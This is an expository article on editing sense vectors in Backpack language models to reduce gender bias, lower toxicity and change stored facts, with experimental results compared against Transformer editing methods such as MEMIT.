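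The test texts are rather odd. Six of the thirteen openings are variations on "My nurse said" and "This one nurse believes that". One reads "A nurse went to chat over to chat before", and with the noun "construction", another becomes "My construction said that". These oddities make the exact ratios a poor guide to ordinary writing, but they don't undermine the comparison between the edited and unedited models, which were tested on the same texts.

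### What else the vector at index 10 does

Removing a vector removes everything it contributes. For two of the professions, Hewitt and colleagues listed some of the words that the vector at index 10 raises or lowers most:

| nurse | Score | developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| professional | +12.21 | She | −15.27 |
| She | +11.62 | herself | −15.14 |
| he | −11.39 | her | −13.02 |
| His | −13.24 | corruption | −12.34 |
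| himself | −13.38 | HR | −12.13 |

Most of these are pronouns, as one would hope, but the vector for "nurse" promotes "professional" slightly more than "She". It does so in every text, because the model multiplies the whole vector by one weight. At a weight of 0.05, for instance, removing the vector would lower the logit of "professional" by 0.61 and that of "She" by 0.58. Relative to a word the vector doesn't affect, each would become a little over half as likely as before. Scaling the vector changes both effects in proportion, so no choice of strength can make "She" less likely without doing the same to "professional".

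For "developer", removing the sense vector would make "corruption" and "HR" more likely, along with the female pronouns. "Corruption" has no obvious connection with gender, though "HR" is arguably part of the stereotype if the model has learned to link women with personnel departments.

Projecting out the difference between "he" and "she" could avoid some of these side effects, since "professional" would then change only to the extent that its word vector points in that direction. For pronouns, however, Hewitt and colleagues only scaled the sense vector. Their bias ratio doesn't measure the side effects because it is based on only two words.

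### Measuring the damage

Skianis and colleagues added the missing measurement. They used 20 profession nouns and six sentence templates, and for each noun picked the sense vector whose scores for "he" and "she" differed most, instead of assuming it would be at index 10. They then halved the vector's weight, set it to zero, or "suppressed" the sense by replacing a weight $a$ with $-|a|$, so that the vector lowers the scores of words it previously raised. Only the differential Backpack has learned to predict with negative weights.

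Bias here is the average of $|\log p(\text{he}) - \log p(\text{she})|$, which is 0 for an even split. Collateral damage is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the edited and unedited predictions, after leaving out gendered words and rescaling the other probabilities to add up to one. If $p$ and $q$ are the rescaled probabilities after and before the edit,

$$\text{KL} = \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

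It is 0 if the edit changed nothing except gendered words. Each cell in the table gives the remaining bias, with the KL divergence in brackets:

| Parameters | Backpack | Unedited | Halved | Removed | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | ordinary | 1.14 | 1.06 (0.002) | 0.98 (0.007) | 0.86 (0.030) |
| 70M | differential | 1.77 | 1.65 (0.006) | 1.58 (0.024) | 1.47 (0.095) |
| 170M | ordinary | 1.74 | 1.42 (0.015) | 1.20 (0.052) | 1.19 (0.173) |
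| 170M | differential | 1.92 | 1.62 (0.004) | 1.38 (0.015) | 1.16 (0.056) |
| 350M | ordinary | 1.29 | 1.08 (0.009) | 0.96 (0.037) | 0.93 (0.233) |
| 350M | differential | 1.49 | 1.29 (0.003) | 1.16 (0.011) | 1.01 (0.042) |

At 170 million parameters, suppression lowers the bias of the differential Backpack by 39.7%, from 1.92 to 1.16, and that of the ordinary one by 31.4%, from 1.74 to 1.19. It does about three times as much damage to the ordinary model, with a KL divergence of 0.173 against 0.056 for the differential one. By Pinsker's inequality, on average the edit moved at most 29% of the probability from some non-gendered words to others in the ordinary model, and at most 17% in the differential one.

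Neither model ends up close to balanced. A gap of 1.16 corresponds to a ratio of $e^{1.16} \approx 3.2$, down from about 6.8. On the scale that Hewitt and colleagues used, that would be roughly 62% of the distance to 1, so "40%" and "62%" can describe the same edit. (The conversion is approximate, because averaging logarithms differs from averaging ratios.)

Skianis and colleagues conclude that the differential Backpack offers the better trade-off from 170 million parameters upward. Editing does remove more bias from the differential model, but that model also starts with more, and its advantage largely disappears when the comparison is of the bias left after editing. At 170 million parameters, the two models are practically tied. Plain removal brings the ordinary Backpack to 1.20 at a KL of 0.052, and suppression brings the differential one to 1.16 at 0.056. At 350 million, plain removal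 in the ordinary Backpack leaves less bias (0.96 against 1.01) and does less damage (0.037 against 0.042). At 70 million, the ordinary model is clearly better by either standard, and Skianis and colleagues do not explain this reversal. They trained and edited only one model of each kind per size for this comparison, so small differences could be chance.

The table also shows why stronger edits stop working. In an ordinary Backpack, the logits are linear in the weight, so suppression moves the gap between the two pronouns exactly twice as far as removal does. At 170 million parameters, removal lowered the average gap by 0.54. Suppression would have lowered it by 1.08 if every text had kept leaning the same way, but the actual drop was 0.55, so the edit must have made the model prefer the other pronoun in some texts. The first half of the removal lowered the average gap by 0.32 and the second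 half by only 0.22, so some texts had already overshot by the time the vector was gone. This fits Hewitt and colleagues' finding that fitting the strength to each profession works better than removing the vector everywhere.

The edits changed perplexity on general text by less than 0.004. KL divergence on the templates is a much more sensitive test for such rare words, though any change in the probability of a non-gendered word counts as damage. If an edit made "caring" less likely after "nurse" and "competent" more likely, KL would rise even though many people would consider the model improved.

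### When a word has more than one token

Most English job titles in these tests are single tokens. In the Chinese model of Sun and Hewitt, every token is one character and most job titles have at least two, so there is no single set of sense vectors for "soldier" or "police". An editor has to change a character instead, such as the one meaning "arms" in the word for "soldier". Sun and Hewitt halved or removed the vector at index 15 of one character in each of four words, and measured the same ratio as in the English experiment:

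| Word | Unedited | Index 15 halved | Index 15 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| soldier | 58.13 | 34.95 | 21.34 |
| police | 23.62 | 14.90 | 9.47 |
| actor | 4.92 | 4.50 | 4.13 |
| teacher | 4.69 | 4.13 | 3.65 |

The two most biased words improve most, moving more than 60% of the way to 1, but they are still far from balanced. "Actor" and "teacher" improve by only 20% and 28%. The corresponding edit to a Transformer has little effect on most of the words, but it lowers "soldier" from 70.32 to 55.55.

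Finding the right vector was harder than in English. A comparison of the vectors for "he" and "she" had suggested that index 3 was the main source of bias. Turning down index 3 reduced the bias of "police" considerably, but the method did not generalize to other words. Sun and Hewitt got a worse result when they removed index 15 from both characters of a word than when they edited only one. They suspect that their model, which has 134 million parameters, spreads information about gender over several vectors, perhaps because it is too small or had too little training.

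This matters for English too, because rarer job titles often consist of several tokens. The edits are also less specific because characters occur in many words, so an edit meant for "soldier" changes the model's predictions after every other word that contains the character for "arms".

### Turning down an index in every word

An editor can scale the sense vector at the same index for every word in the vocabulary instead of treating words one at a time. Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, did this in a search engine. They replaced the word predictions of the 170-million-parameter English Backpack with a single relevance score and trained the model to rank passages on MS MARCO, which has about 530,000 training queries.

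The researchers looked for indices that matter for gender by comparing the vectors of opposed words, such as "he" and "she" or "man" and "woman", at each index. They treated the indices where the two vectors differed most in direction as sensitive to gender. They then multiplied the weights at the two most sensitive indices by 0.7 or 0.5 for every word in the query and the passage, with no further training.

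They measured bias on 1,765 queries without gendered words by comparing how often "she", "woman" and "her" appeared in the top results with how often "he", "man" and "him" did. With the weights halved, the bias score for the top ten results fell from 0.064 to 0.053, and a simpler score, which records only whether such words appear, fell from 0.047 to 0.039. Both are reductions of about 17%. For the top forty results, the reduction was about 10%. The ranking got slightly worse, with its mean reciprocal rank (which is higher the nearer the first relevant passage is to the top) falling from 0.334 to 0.325. A ranker built on GPT-2 scored 0.316.

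Both the harm and the benefit of the edit are small. BM25, a classic method that only matches words and has no learned associations, scored 0.062 on the first measure, almost the same as the unedited Backpack, so much of the imbalance probably comes from the passages themselves. The measure also can't separate stereotypes from relevant facts. For example, good answers to a query about pregnancy will mention women even if the query contains no gendered words, and a ranker that demoted those answers would look fairer on this measure.

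Afzali and colleagues' ranker also lacks the linearity that makes sense edits predictable, because it passes the weighted sum through a small non-linear network to produce a score. Halving the sense vectors at one index still changes the sum in a known way, but it can raise or lower a passage's score.

A broader edit, meant to make the same English Backpack write less abusive text, went much worse. Agrawal, Dixit and Gupta tried it in a Stanford student project, *Controlling Toxicity using Backpacks*. Toxicity has no pair of words like "he" and "she", so they had the model continue many sentences from the web and scored the results with an automatic classifier. A sense vector got a high toxicity score if it received a lot of weight in texts that the classifier rated toxic. They then divided the vectors into five groups by score and multiplied each group by a different number.

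The best setting left the most toxic group unchanged and strengthened the others by up to a factor of two. The share of toxic texts fell only slightly, from 6.3% to 5.5%, because 977 prompts went from a toxic continuation to a harmless one while 818 went from harmless to toxic. Every setting that turned a whole group down ruined the writing. These settings scored 0.07 or less on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text on a scale from 0 to 1. The unedited model scored 0.70.

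Something other than toxicity may partly explain both results. Multiplying all the sense vectors by the same number scales all the logits together, which makes the model's choice of words more or less predictable without targeting any particular meaning. Strengthening most of the vectors comes close to doing this. A setting that scaled all five groups equally would separate the two effects, but Agrawal and colleagues do not list one.

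An edit guided by Agrawal and colleagues' toxicity scores could change the wrong vectors. The words with the highest-scoring vectors included "homosexuals", "Islam" and "Indian", alongside "trash", "But" and "Dust". The researchers found this reassuring, since online abuse often targets such groups. But the harmful association is between the group and the abuse, and turning down the vectors of "Islam" would also weaken whatever those vectors contribute to ordinary sentences about Islam.

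### Beyond two pronouns and one profession

The positive results come mainly from short texts about occupations, and from only two pronouns, "he" and "she". The bias ratio leaves out "they", so a model that gives "they" a probability of 90% and splits the rest equally between "he" and "she" scores the same as one that never uses "they" and splits everything equally between the other two. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that removing the vector at index 10 made "they" slightly more likely relative to "he" and "she", but did not include this in the measure. Skianis and colleagues say that their test omits non-binary people, languages other than English, and the many forms of bias that do not involve pronouns.

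Those other forms may be harder to edit. Finding a gendered vector by subtraction requires two tokens that differ in little except gender. There is no such pair for the bias of a model that describes male managers as decisive and female ones as bossy, and the toxicity project shows what can happen when an editor has to rely on a classifier instead. A single score per noun also hides differences between the noun's meanings, such as a secretary who types letters and a secretary of state. Bias may also survive in forms that no linear edit removes.

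Within occupations, the largest omission is text that already gives the person's gender. The arithmetic of the Backpack allows a prediction here. As an invented example, suppose an earlier "she" adds 3 to the logit of "she" minus that of "he", an earlier "he" subtracts 3, and the gendered vector of "nurse" adds 1.8. Counting only the two pronouns, the model would choose the one that agrees with the text this often:

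| Earlier pronoun | Unedited | Vector removed | Vector suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 99% | 95% | 77% |
| he | 77% | 95% | 99% |

Removal does little harm after "she" and corrects much of the error after "he". Suppression creates the opposite error, in which the model tends to treat a nurse as a man even though the text has said she is a woman. An editor who looked only at texts without an earlier pronoun could easily miss this. Hewitt and colleagues included texts with an earlier pronoun as hard negatives when they later fine-tuned sense vectors, but none of the experiments that scaled, removed or suppressed a vector included them.

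## Rewriting sense vectors to change facts and stereotypes

Turning down a sense vector weakens whatever the vector promotes but puts nothing in its place. That is enough when the aim is an even split between "he" and "she", but correcting a wrong fact requires making a different answer likely. Researchers have rewritten sense vectors either with a formula that swaps one word for another or by training on short examples. They have tried the training method on facts, pronouns and stereotypes such as the coldhearted researcher.

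### Replacing Apple with HP

The designers of the Backpack tried the formula in 2023 on the word "MacBook". They wanted the model to mention HP wherever it would otherwise have mentioned Apple. Write $r$ for the word vector of "Apple", which the edit removes, and $a$ for that of "HP", which it adds. Each sense vector $v$ of "MacBook" becomes

$$v' = v + \frac{v \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\left(\frac{a}{\phi} - r\right), \qquad \phi = \frac{\|a\|^2}{\|r\|^2}.$$

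The dot product $v \cdot r$ is the score that the sense gives to "Apple". The edit therefore changes a sense a lot if it strongly promotes "Apple" and leaves it unchanged if it is unrelated to the company. The term $\phi$ corrects for the different lengths of the two word vectors.

With vectors of only two entries, let $r = (2, 0)$, $a = (0, 1)$ and $v = (3, 1)$. Before the edit, the sense gives "Apple" a score of 6 and "HP" a score of 1. The fraction is $6/4 = 1.5$, and $a/\phi$ is $(0, 4)$, so

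$$v' = (3, 1) + 1.5\,\big[(0, 4) - (2, 0)\big] = (0, 7).$$

"Apple" now scores 0 and "HP" scores 7, its own 1 plus the 6 that "Apple" had.

The designers printed the formula with the squared length of a sense vector of "Apple" in the denominator, instead of the squared length of its word vector. This is probably a misprint, because they describe the operation as a projection, and a projection has to divide by $\|r\|^2$. Using the printed denominator would change the result. If that sense vector had a squared length of 8, the fraction would be 0.75 and "Apple" would keep half its score. If it had a squared length of 2, the score would drop to −6.

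Even with the right denominator, the edit removes "Apple" completely only when the two word vectors are at right angles. Names of computer makers appear in similar texts, so their vectors probably point partly in the same direction, and adding "HP" brings some of "Apple" back. If the vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.5, half of the original score for "Apple" returns. An editor could prevent this by first removing Apple's direction from the vector for "HP".

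The published evidence consists of three sample texts, two about the MacBook and one in which the football player Tom Brady is linked to the Colts instead of the Patriots. In one MacBook sample, a sentence about what made the MacBook famous moves on to HP and its "Linux-based computing strategy". In the other, the MacBook appears in 2000, "when HP followed up" with a flood of laptops. Both samples are coherent, with HP in Apple's place, but neither clearly identifies HP as the manufacturer, and the second reads as if HP were responding to another company's product. We would expect this from the algebra, because the edit raises the score of "HP" after "MacBook" without representing how the two are related. The designers called the method a proof of concept and did not count how often it worked.

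### Learning from one plain sentence

In 2024, Hewitt and colleagues tested sense edits under much harder conditions. For most behaviours, the editor supplies one plain sentence, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", and the edited model must then apply it in a different kind of text. For capitals, the training sentences average about 10 tokens, while the test texts are paragraphs written by GPT-4, averaging about 110 tokens, that mention the country and lead up to its capital.

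They built six tasks:

| Task | Training example | Success on a test text |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | The capital of Romania is Bucuresti | The capital gets at least 20% |
| Chief executives | The CEO of Renault is Luca de Meo | The name gets at least 5% |
| Recent entities | A paragraph about the singer Phoebe Bridgers | A related name gets at least 5% |
| Stereotypes | An aspect of researchers is coldhearted (to discourage) | The stereotyped word gets less than 0.1% |
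| Pronouns | The nurse said he/she | The two are within a factor of 1.5 |
| Verb forms | The pilots screen (not "screens") incoming flight data | The right form is 16 times as likely |

The thresholds for facts are low because a text can usually continue in several acceptable ways. "The capital of Mauritius is" could be followed by "the" or "near" as well as by "Port Louis". The stereotypes come from StereoSet, a dataset that pairs groups of people with attributes commonly ascribed to them.

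To decide which vectors to train, the method scores each sense vector $c$ by the weight it receives:

$$\text{importance}(c) = \sum_t \alpha_{tc} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \alpha_{tc}\Big]$$

The first sum runs over the tokens of the continuation in the training example, such as "Port Louis". For pronouns, it covers both "he" and "she". The second term is the average weight of the vector in ordinary text, and $\lambda$ is usually 1,000. A sense of "the" gets a large penalty because it receives weight almost everywhere, while a sense of "Mauritius" gets hardly any penalty.

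The score does not depend on what a vector contains. For "nurse", the method may well select vectors other than the one at index 10, as long as the model relies on them when predicting a pronoun. The pronoun task had 20 training examples and used eight vectors for each, so the edit changed at most 160 of the model's 804,112 sense vectors.

A penalty during training discourages changes to the model's predictions on ordinary text. Hewitt and colleagues tried 25 random combinations of settings for each task and method, then applied the best one to new examples.

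### What training does to a vector

When the aim is to make a word $y$ more likely, training moves the sense vector in the direction

$$\alpha\,\Big(E_y - \sum_w p(w)\,E_w\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the sense in the training example. The vector moves toward the word vector of $y$ and away from the average of the words that the model currently predicts. As Hewitt and colleagues point out, word2vec learns in much the same way.

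The effect of any sense edit on a later text depends on the weight the sense receives there. A sense of "Mauritius" with a high weight in the training sentence may have a low weight in a long paragraph about beaches, and fine-tuning the sense vectors doesn't change these weights.

For pronouns, training minimises $|\log p(\text{he}) - \log p(\text{she})|$. The averages cancel, and the direction becomes $\alpha\,(E_{\text{he}} - E_{\text{she}})$ or its opposite. The optimizer rescales each entry, so the actual steps follow this direction only roughly. Removing the whole vector at index 10 makes "professional" less likely along with "She". Training has the advantage of changing "professional" mainly to the extent that its word vector is more similar to one pronoun's than to the other's. It also has a natural stopping point, when the two pronouns are equally likely.

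Training against stereotypes has no such stopping point, because it minimises $\log p(\text{coldhearted})$, which can fall without limit. Only the penalty and the cap on damage constrain it.

The method can store a fact in a piece of a word that has no meaning of its own. For example, the tokenizer splits "Nauru" into pieces, one of which is "aur". Given "The capital of Nauru is Yaren", the method picks sense vectors of "aur", and training raises their scores for "Y" and "aren", the two pieces of "Yaren". Any other word that contains the piece "aur" will then promote "Y" and "aren" too, in proportion to the weight on the edited vectors. This may never matter for such a rare piece, but the Chinese Backpack had the same problem with the character for "arms" in "soldier".

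### Better than other methods, but mostly still failing

The table gives the share of test texts that the 170-million-parameter Backpack passed before editing, and the gain in percentage points from sense fine-tuning under each cap. The last column gives the gain from fine-tuning all the model's parameters under the strictest cap.

| Task | Before | 0.1% cap | 0.01% cap | 0.001% cap | All parameters, 0.001% cap |
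|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 9.9 | +8.2 | +4.3 | +2.6 | +2.0 |
| Chief executives | 3.1 | +4.9 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +0.2 |
| Recent entities | 23.0 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Stereotypes | 76.3 | +7.8 | +3.8 | +1.9 | 0.0 |
| Pronouns | 9.2 | +13.9 | +11.7 | +12.0 | −0.5 |
| Verb forms | 56.4 | +16.4 | +15.1 | +10.6 | 0.0 |
| Average | 29.6 | +8.6 | +6.0 | +4.8 | +0.3 |

Under the strictest cap, sense fine-tuning gains 4.8 points on average, compared with 0.3 for full fine-tuning and 0.1 for LoRA, a method that trains small additions to some of the network's matrices. Sense fine-tuning's advantage shrinks as the cap loosens. With a cap of 0.1%, full fine-tuning gains 5.7 points and does slightly better than sense fine-tuning on chief executives, verb forms and recent entities.

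Most edits nevertheless fail. The best result for pronouns is 9.2 plus 13.9, or 23.1%, so the model still favours one pronoun by more than a factor of 1.5 in more than three quarters of the test sentences. It gives the right capital enough probability in at most 18.1% of the paragraphs, and the right chief executive in 8.0%. A pass mark hides partial progress, however, because a sentence in which "she" goes from six times as likely as "he" to twice as likely fails both before and after the edit.

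Loosening the cap a hundredfold hardly improves the results for pronouns. The three gains are between 11.7 and 13.9 points, with standard errors a little above 1, so Hewitt and colleagues did not weaken the edit much by protecting the rest of the model. Something else limits the edit, probably the weights that vary from text to text and the part of the association that comes from other words.

Scores on the stereotype task look better mainly because they were already high before editing, when the model gave the stereotyped word less than 0.1% probability in 76.3% of cases. A weak model can pass by spreading its probability over many words, and Hewitt and colleagues think the smallest Transformers they tested did well because they had not yet learned the stereotypes. The much larger GPT-J started lower, at 68.9%. In the Backpack, sense fine-tuning fixed about a third of the remaining failures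 under the loosest cap and 8% under the strictest. The test also doesn't measure the probability of the opposite attribute, so a model that gave "coldhearted" 0.09% and "warmhearted" almost nothing would pass.

### Damage close to the edit

Each of the six tasks has its own hard negatives. For capitals, these are texts where the correct continuation is another city in the same country, such as Kyoto in a passage on Japan's temples. For stereotypes, they are dictionary definitions of the groups. The measure is $-\log p$ of the correct continuation, so an increase means the model got worse.

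| Task | What the model should still predict | Before | 0.1% cap | 0.01% cap | 0.001% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Other cities in the country | 10.8 | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chief executives | Heads of companies not in the training set | 18.2 | +0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recent entities | Facts about older entities | 8.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Stereotypes | Definitions of the groups | 51.9 | +7.2 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
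| Pronouns | The pronoun already used for the person | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Verb forms | Sensible sentences with the same nouns and verbs | 58.1 | +5.4 | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| Average | | 24.8 | +2.2 | +0.4 | 0.0 |

An increase of 7.2 makes a whole definition about 1,300 times less likely, though the loss is spread over all its words. The model got 14% worse at defining the groups, while the cap kept it from getting more than 0.1% worse at predicting text in general. An editor who checked only general text would have missed the damage to the definitions. Pushing "coldhearted" away from "researchers" evidently also pushed away words needed to explain what researchers are.

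The strictest cap almost eliminates the damage but limits the gain on stereotypes to 1.9 points. The middle setting is arguably the best compromise, with a gain of 3.8 points and definitions about 1% worse.

Full fine-tuning and LoRA did far less damage on the hard negatives than fine-tuning the sense vectors, and often improved the model's results on them. Under the stricter caps this means little, because these methods barely changed the model's behaviour. Under the loosest cap it counts in favour of full fine-tuning, which gained 5.7 points on average with no overall loss on the hard negatives. On this measure, fine-tuning the sense vectors was less specific, even though they are in theory easier to edit precisely.

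The pronoun result is the most encouraging. The edit made the two pronouns more balanced when the text gave no gender, and it did not change the average on texts that had already used a pronoun. This fits how the model works, because the earlier "she" has its own sense vectors, which the edit to "nurse" does not change. But the average combines texts with different pronouns, so it could also have stayed the same if the edit made the model slightly worse at repeating "she" for a nurse and slightly better at repeating "he".

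### Lending the edit to a larger model

GPT-J is an ordinary Transformer without sense vectors, but it uses the same tokens as the Backpack. Hewitt and colleagues could therefore add to its predictions whatever the edit had changed in the small model:

$$\log p_{\text{new}} = \log p_{\text{GPT-J}} + \beta\,\big(\log p_{\text{edited}} - \log p_{\text{original}}\big) + \text{constant}$$

The last two probabilities come from the Backpack after and before editing, and $\beta$ is as close to 1 as the cap allows. Sense edits leave the contextualization weights unchanged, so computing them once is enough for both versions.

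Under the strictest cap, this correction improved GPT-J by 4.1 points on average, while LoRA improved it by 1.0 and full fine-tuning didn't improve it at all. Under the middle cap, LoRA did slightly better than the correction (6.1 points against 5.6). Under the loosest cap, both conventional methods did better, with 11.5 points for full fine-tuning and 10.8 for LoRA, against 8.3 for the correction. The damage also carries over to GPT-J, which got 21% worse at definitions of the groups in the stereotype task under the loosest cap.

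For pronouns, the correction gained only 4.7 to 6.1 points, about half of what the same edits achieved in the Backpack. This is probably because the correction is sized for the Backpack's bias, not GPT-J's. If the edit lowers "she" relative to "he" by 1 on the logit scale in the Backpack, then with $\beta = 1$ it does the same in GPT-J, however strong GPT-J's original preference was. A preference of 2 for "she" would fall to 1, which is still a clear bias, while a preference of 0.3 would become a preference of 0.7 for "he".

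Full fine-tuning of GPT-J under the loosest cap gained 22.1 points on pronouns, more than sense fine-tuning gained in any setting, and results on the hard negatives worsened by only 0.04. An organisation that can accept 0.1% more error on general text may therefore not need sense vectors for this problem.

### Telling an editor which word matters

MEMIT, an editing method for Transformers, relies heavily on the user marking the subject of the statement to be edited, such as "Romania" in "The capital of Romania is". It calculates what the internal vector at the subject's last token would have to be for the model to give the new answer, then adjusts several layers to produce that vector.

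Hewitt and colleagues tried MEMIT on Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter Transformer, under the middle cap. They ran one version with the subject properly marked and another with only the sentence, as they did for sense fine-tuning. In the second version, MEMIT had to treat the whole phrase "The capital of Romania is" as the subject.

| Task | Subject not marked | Subject marked |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | +2.7 | +21.0 |
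| Chief executives | +1.7 | +21.8 |
| Stereotypes | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Pronouns | +7.3 | +32.2 |
| Verb forms | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Marking "nurse" as the subject raised MEMIT's gain on pronouns from 7.3 points to 32.2, which surprised Hewitt and colleagues because MEMIT was designed for editing facts. Sense fine-tuning has no such label, so it uses a formula based on the weights to select the right word. The two methods ran on very different models, so the 32.2 is not directly comparable with the Backpack's 11.7. Still, the result suggests that much of the benefit comes from attaching the change to the right word, which is also possible in a Transformer once somebody identifies that word. Neither version of MEMIT had much effect on stereotypes.

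### One name for two things, and two names for one

An edit to a word's sense vectors applies to everything the word can name. "Georgia" is a country with its capital at Tbilisi and an American state with its capital at Atlanta, and the word has the same sense vectors in both meanings. Suppose an edit adds 4 to one sense's score for "Tbilisi". If that sense has a weight of 0.3 in texts about the country and 0.2 in texts about the state, "Tbilisi" becomes about 3.3 times as likely in the first and 2.2 times in the second, relative to words the edit doesn't affect.

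For facts like this one, the overlap is often harmless. If the model gives "Tbilisi" a probability of one in ten thousand in a text about Atlanta, doubling that probability makes no practical difference. The overlap matters more for pronouns, because both "he" and "she" are plausible after almost any mention of a person. For example, a model might tend to predict "he" for anyone called King, perhaps because its training data contains so much text about kings. An edit to "King" that reduced this tendency for the tennis player Billie Jean King would also make "he" less likely after "King Charles", unless the model weighted the senses of "King" differently in the two cases.

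The hard negatives of Hewitt and colleagues do not include different things with the same name. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests what else changes when an editor changes a fact. RippleEdits also leaves out different things with the same name, but it does include single things with several names. For example, after an edit to the siblings of the musician Prince, a model should give the same answer for "Prince Roger Nelson".

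Transformers had an accuracy of at least 86.8% on aliases with every combination of model and method that Cohen and colleagues tried. They made the edits one at a time and counted only those that had worked for the original name. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 839 edits from the same benchmark in succession and counted all of them. Their scores for aliases ranged from 53% to 77%.

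Editing a word's sense vectors in a Backpack is guaranteed not to affect texts that lack the word, which is a drawback when the correction should also apply to related words. Changing the sense vectors of "Myanmar" cannot affect any prediction in a text that contains only "Burma", because the two words share no vectors. An edit to "Prince" can affect predictions in a text that uses "Prince Roger Nelson", since that name includes the token "Prince". For stereotypes, an editor who has corrected "nurse" still has to correct "nurses", "RN" and "midwife" separately. However, the editor can list the words to change, without having to guess how far a change has spread inside the network.

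### Facts that should change together

If Lionel Messi moves to another football club, the league he plays in may change too, and perhaps the country he lives in, but his mother stays the same. Cohen and colleagues call the changes that follow from an edit its ripple effects. Besides aliases, RippleEdits tests logical consequences (if Nicholas becomes Prince's brother, then Prince is Nicholas's brother), two kinds of question that combine the new fact with another one, and two kinds of fact that should stay the same.

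They tested three methods that change a model's parameters, including MEMIT and its predecessor ROME. The methods averaged between 38% and 66%, although the scoring covered only successful edits and related facts that the model already knew. In GPT-J, ROME got 53.8% of the logical consequences right for randomly chosen facts but only 5.5% for facts about well-known subjects, perhaps because so many other facts depend on them.

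Adding the new fact to the input text after the words "Imagine that", without changing the model's parameters, gave the best results. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 points on average.

These studies did not run RippleEdits on a Backpack, but the architecture implies that the model cannot build on an edited fact within a single prediction. Suppose an editor has replaced Apple with HP in "MacBook", and the model must complete "The head of the company that makes the MacBook is". A correct answer takes two steps, from the MacBook to HP and from HP to the person who runs it. The edit changes only the final sum, and the Transformer that computes the weights never receives it. The names of HP's managers therefore become more likely only to the extent that their word vectors resemble the one for "HP". Once the model has written "HP", the word becomes part of the input with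 its own sense vectors, so the model could reach the answer by writing out the intermediate step. Stating the new fact in the text would also make it available to the Transformer.

Failing to spread is not the only danger. Huang and colleagues applied five editing methods to GPT-J and measured both sides of the problem:

- On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did change.
- Of the facts that the model had right and should have kept, it got 64.7% wrong afterwards.

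Facts whose internal representations lay close together were damaged most, though this is a correlation and not the result of a controlled experiment. Before an edit, Huang and colleagues' own method lists the related facts that should change and those that should not, then searches for an update that satisfies both requirements. If it finds none, it rejects the edit. In an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the method was 72.1% accurate on the logical consequences of edits, compared with 63.1% for the best earlier method, and it preserved 72.4% of unrelated facts about the subject, compared with 58.7%. The edits themselves succeeded slightly less often (96.2% against 99.2%).

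The same approach would suit a Backpack, because logical rules supply the consequences of an edit and the editor trains on each one, so the model doesn't have to infer them. Stereotypes are harder to edit this way because their associations don't follow from one another by a rule. A model that links nurses with "she" may also link them with husbands, motherhood and gentleness. Balancing "he" and "she" changes these other links only through overlapping word vectors, so somebody has to think of each link and write an example for it.

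### Several edits to the same word

An editor who does write all those examples changes the same word many times. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this in Transformers. They assembled 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 related facts each, and compared editing several facts about one subject with making the same number of edits across different subjects. With ROME, MEMIT and a related method called PMET, the edits to a single subject worked much less well because later edits undid earlier ones. Three other methods were largely unaffected, but they were worse at editing in general.

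The cause is how the three methods store a fact. They treat a layer of the network as a matrix $W$ that turns a key $k$ into a value $v$, so that $Wk = v$. They compute the key from the last token of the subject, regardless of which fact about the subject is being edited. The keys for "James plays for" and "James is a citizen of" are then almost identical, and one matrix cannot turn the same key into two different values. Duan and colleagues found that the keys for pairs of edits to the same subject had a cosine similarity close to 1, and that the first edit of the pair had often stopped working.

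Sense vectors avoid part of this problem because edits to them add up, so promoting "USA" need not erase an earlier edit that promoted "Lakers". But the vector then promotes both words in every text. If an editor adds 5 to each score and the sense has a weight of 0.3, both logits rise by 1.5 after "James plays for the" and after "James is a citizen of the". The edits make both answers more likely relative to other words, but which of the two ranks higher still depends on words such as "plays" and "citizen". A Backpack could separate the facts by storing them in different sense vectors of "James", provided that it weights those vectors differently in the two sentences.

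When removing stereotypes, it is less of a problem if the changes from separate edits add up, because the editor usually wants to weaken several of a word's associations at once. The changes can still interfere when their directions overlap. For example, an edit that makes "gentle" less likely after "nurse" may also shift the balance between "he" and "she" that an earlier edit had set. Sense fine-tuning reduces this risk by training on all the examples together, so it helps to include the old examples again when adding a new one later.

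## Where one word sense ends and another begins

An edit to the associations of Georgia the country should not affect those of Georgia the American state, and it is easy to tell which of the two a text is about. The uses of most words are harder to sort. *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous* (Trott and Bergen, 2023) cites an estimate that about 7% of English words have unrelated meanings, as "bank" does, while about 84% have related ones. Linguists have tests for whether two related uses belong to the same sense, but the tests often conflict, and some dictionary-makers have come to doubt that words have fixed senses at all. If they are right, then when an editor wants to weaken an association in only one sense of a word, there may be no settled fact about which uses belong to that sense.

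### Three tests for separate senses

A word can cover different things without having several senses. "Neighbour" applies to men and women, but nobody hearing "our neighbour is leaving" would ask which sense the speaker meant. Linguists call such a word vague, meaning that its one sense leaves the detail open. "Plain", however, has more than one sense, so a listener who hears "she is a plain girl" may well ask whether it means unattractive or unsophisticated. In *Sense individuation*, Geeraerts gives both examples and describes three kinds of test for telling a vague word from one with several senses.

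The truth test comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A word has two senses if it can be both true and false of the same thing. Sandeman is a port (a fortified wine) and is not a port (a harbour), so "port" has at least two senses.

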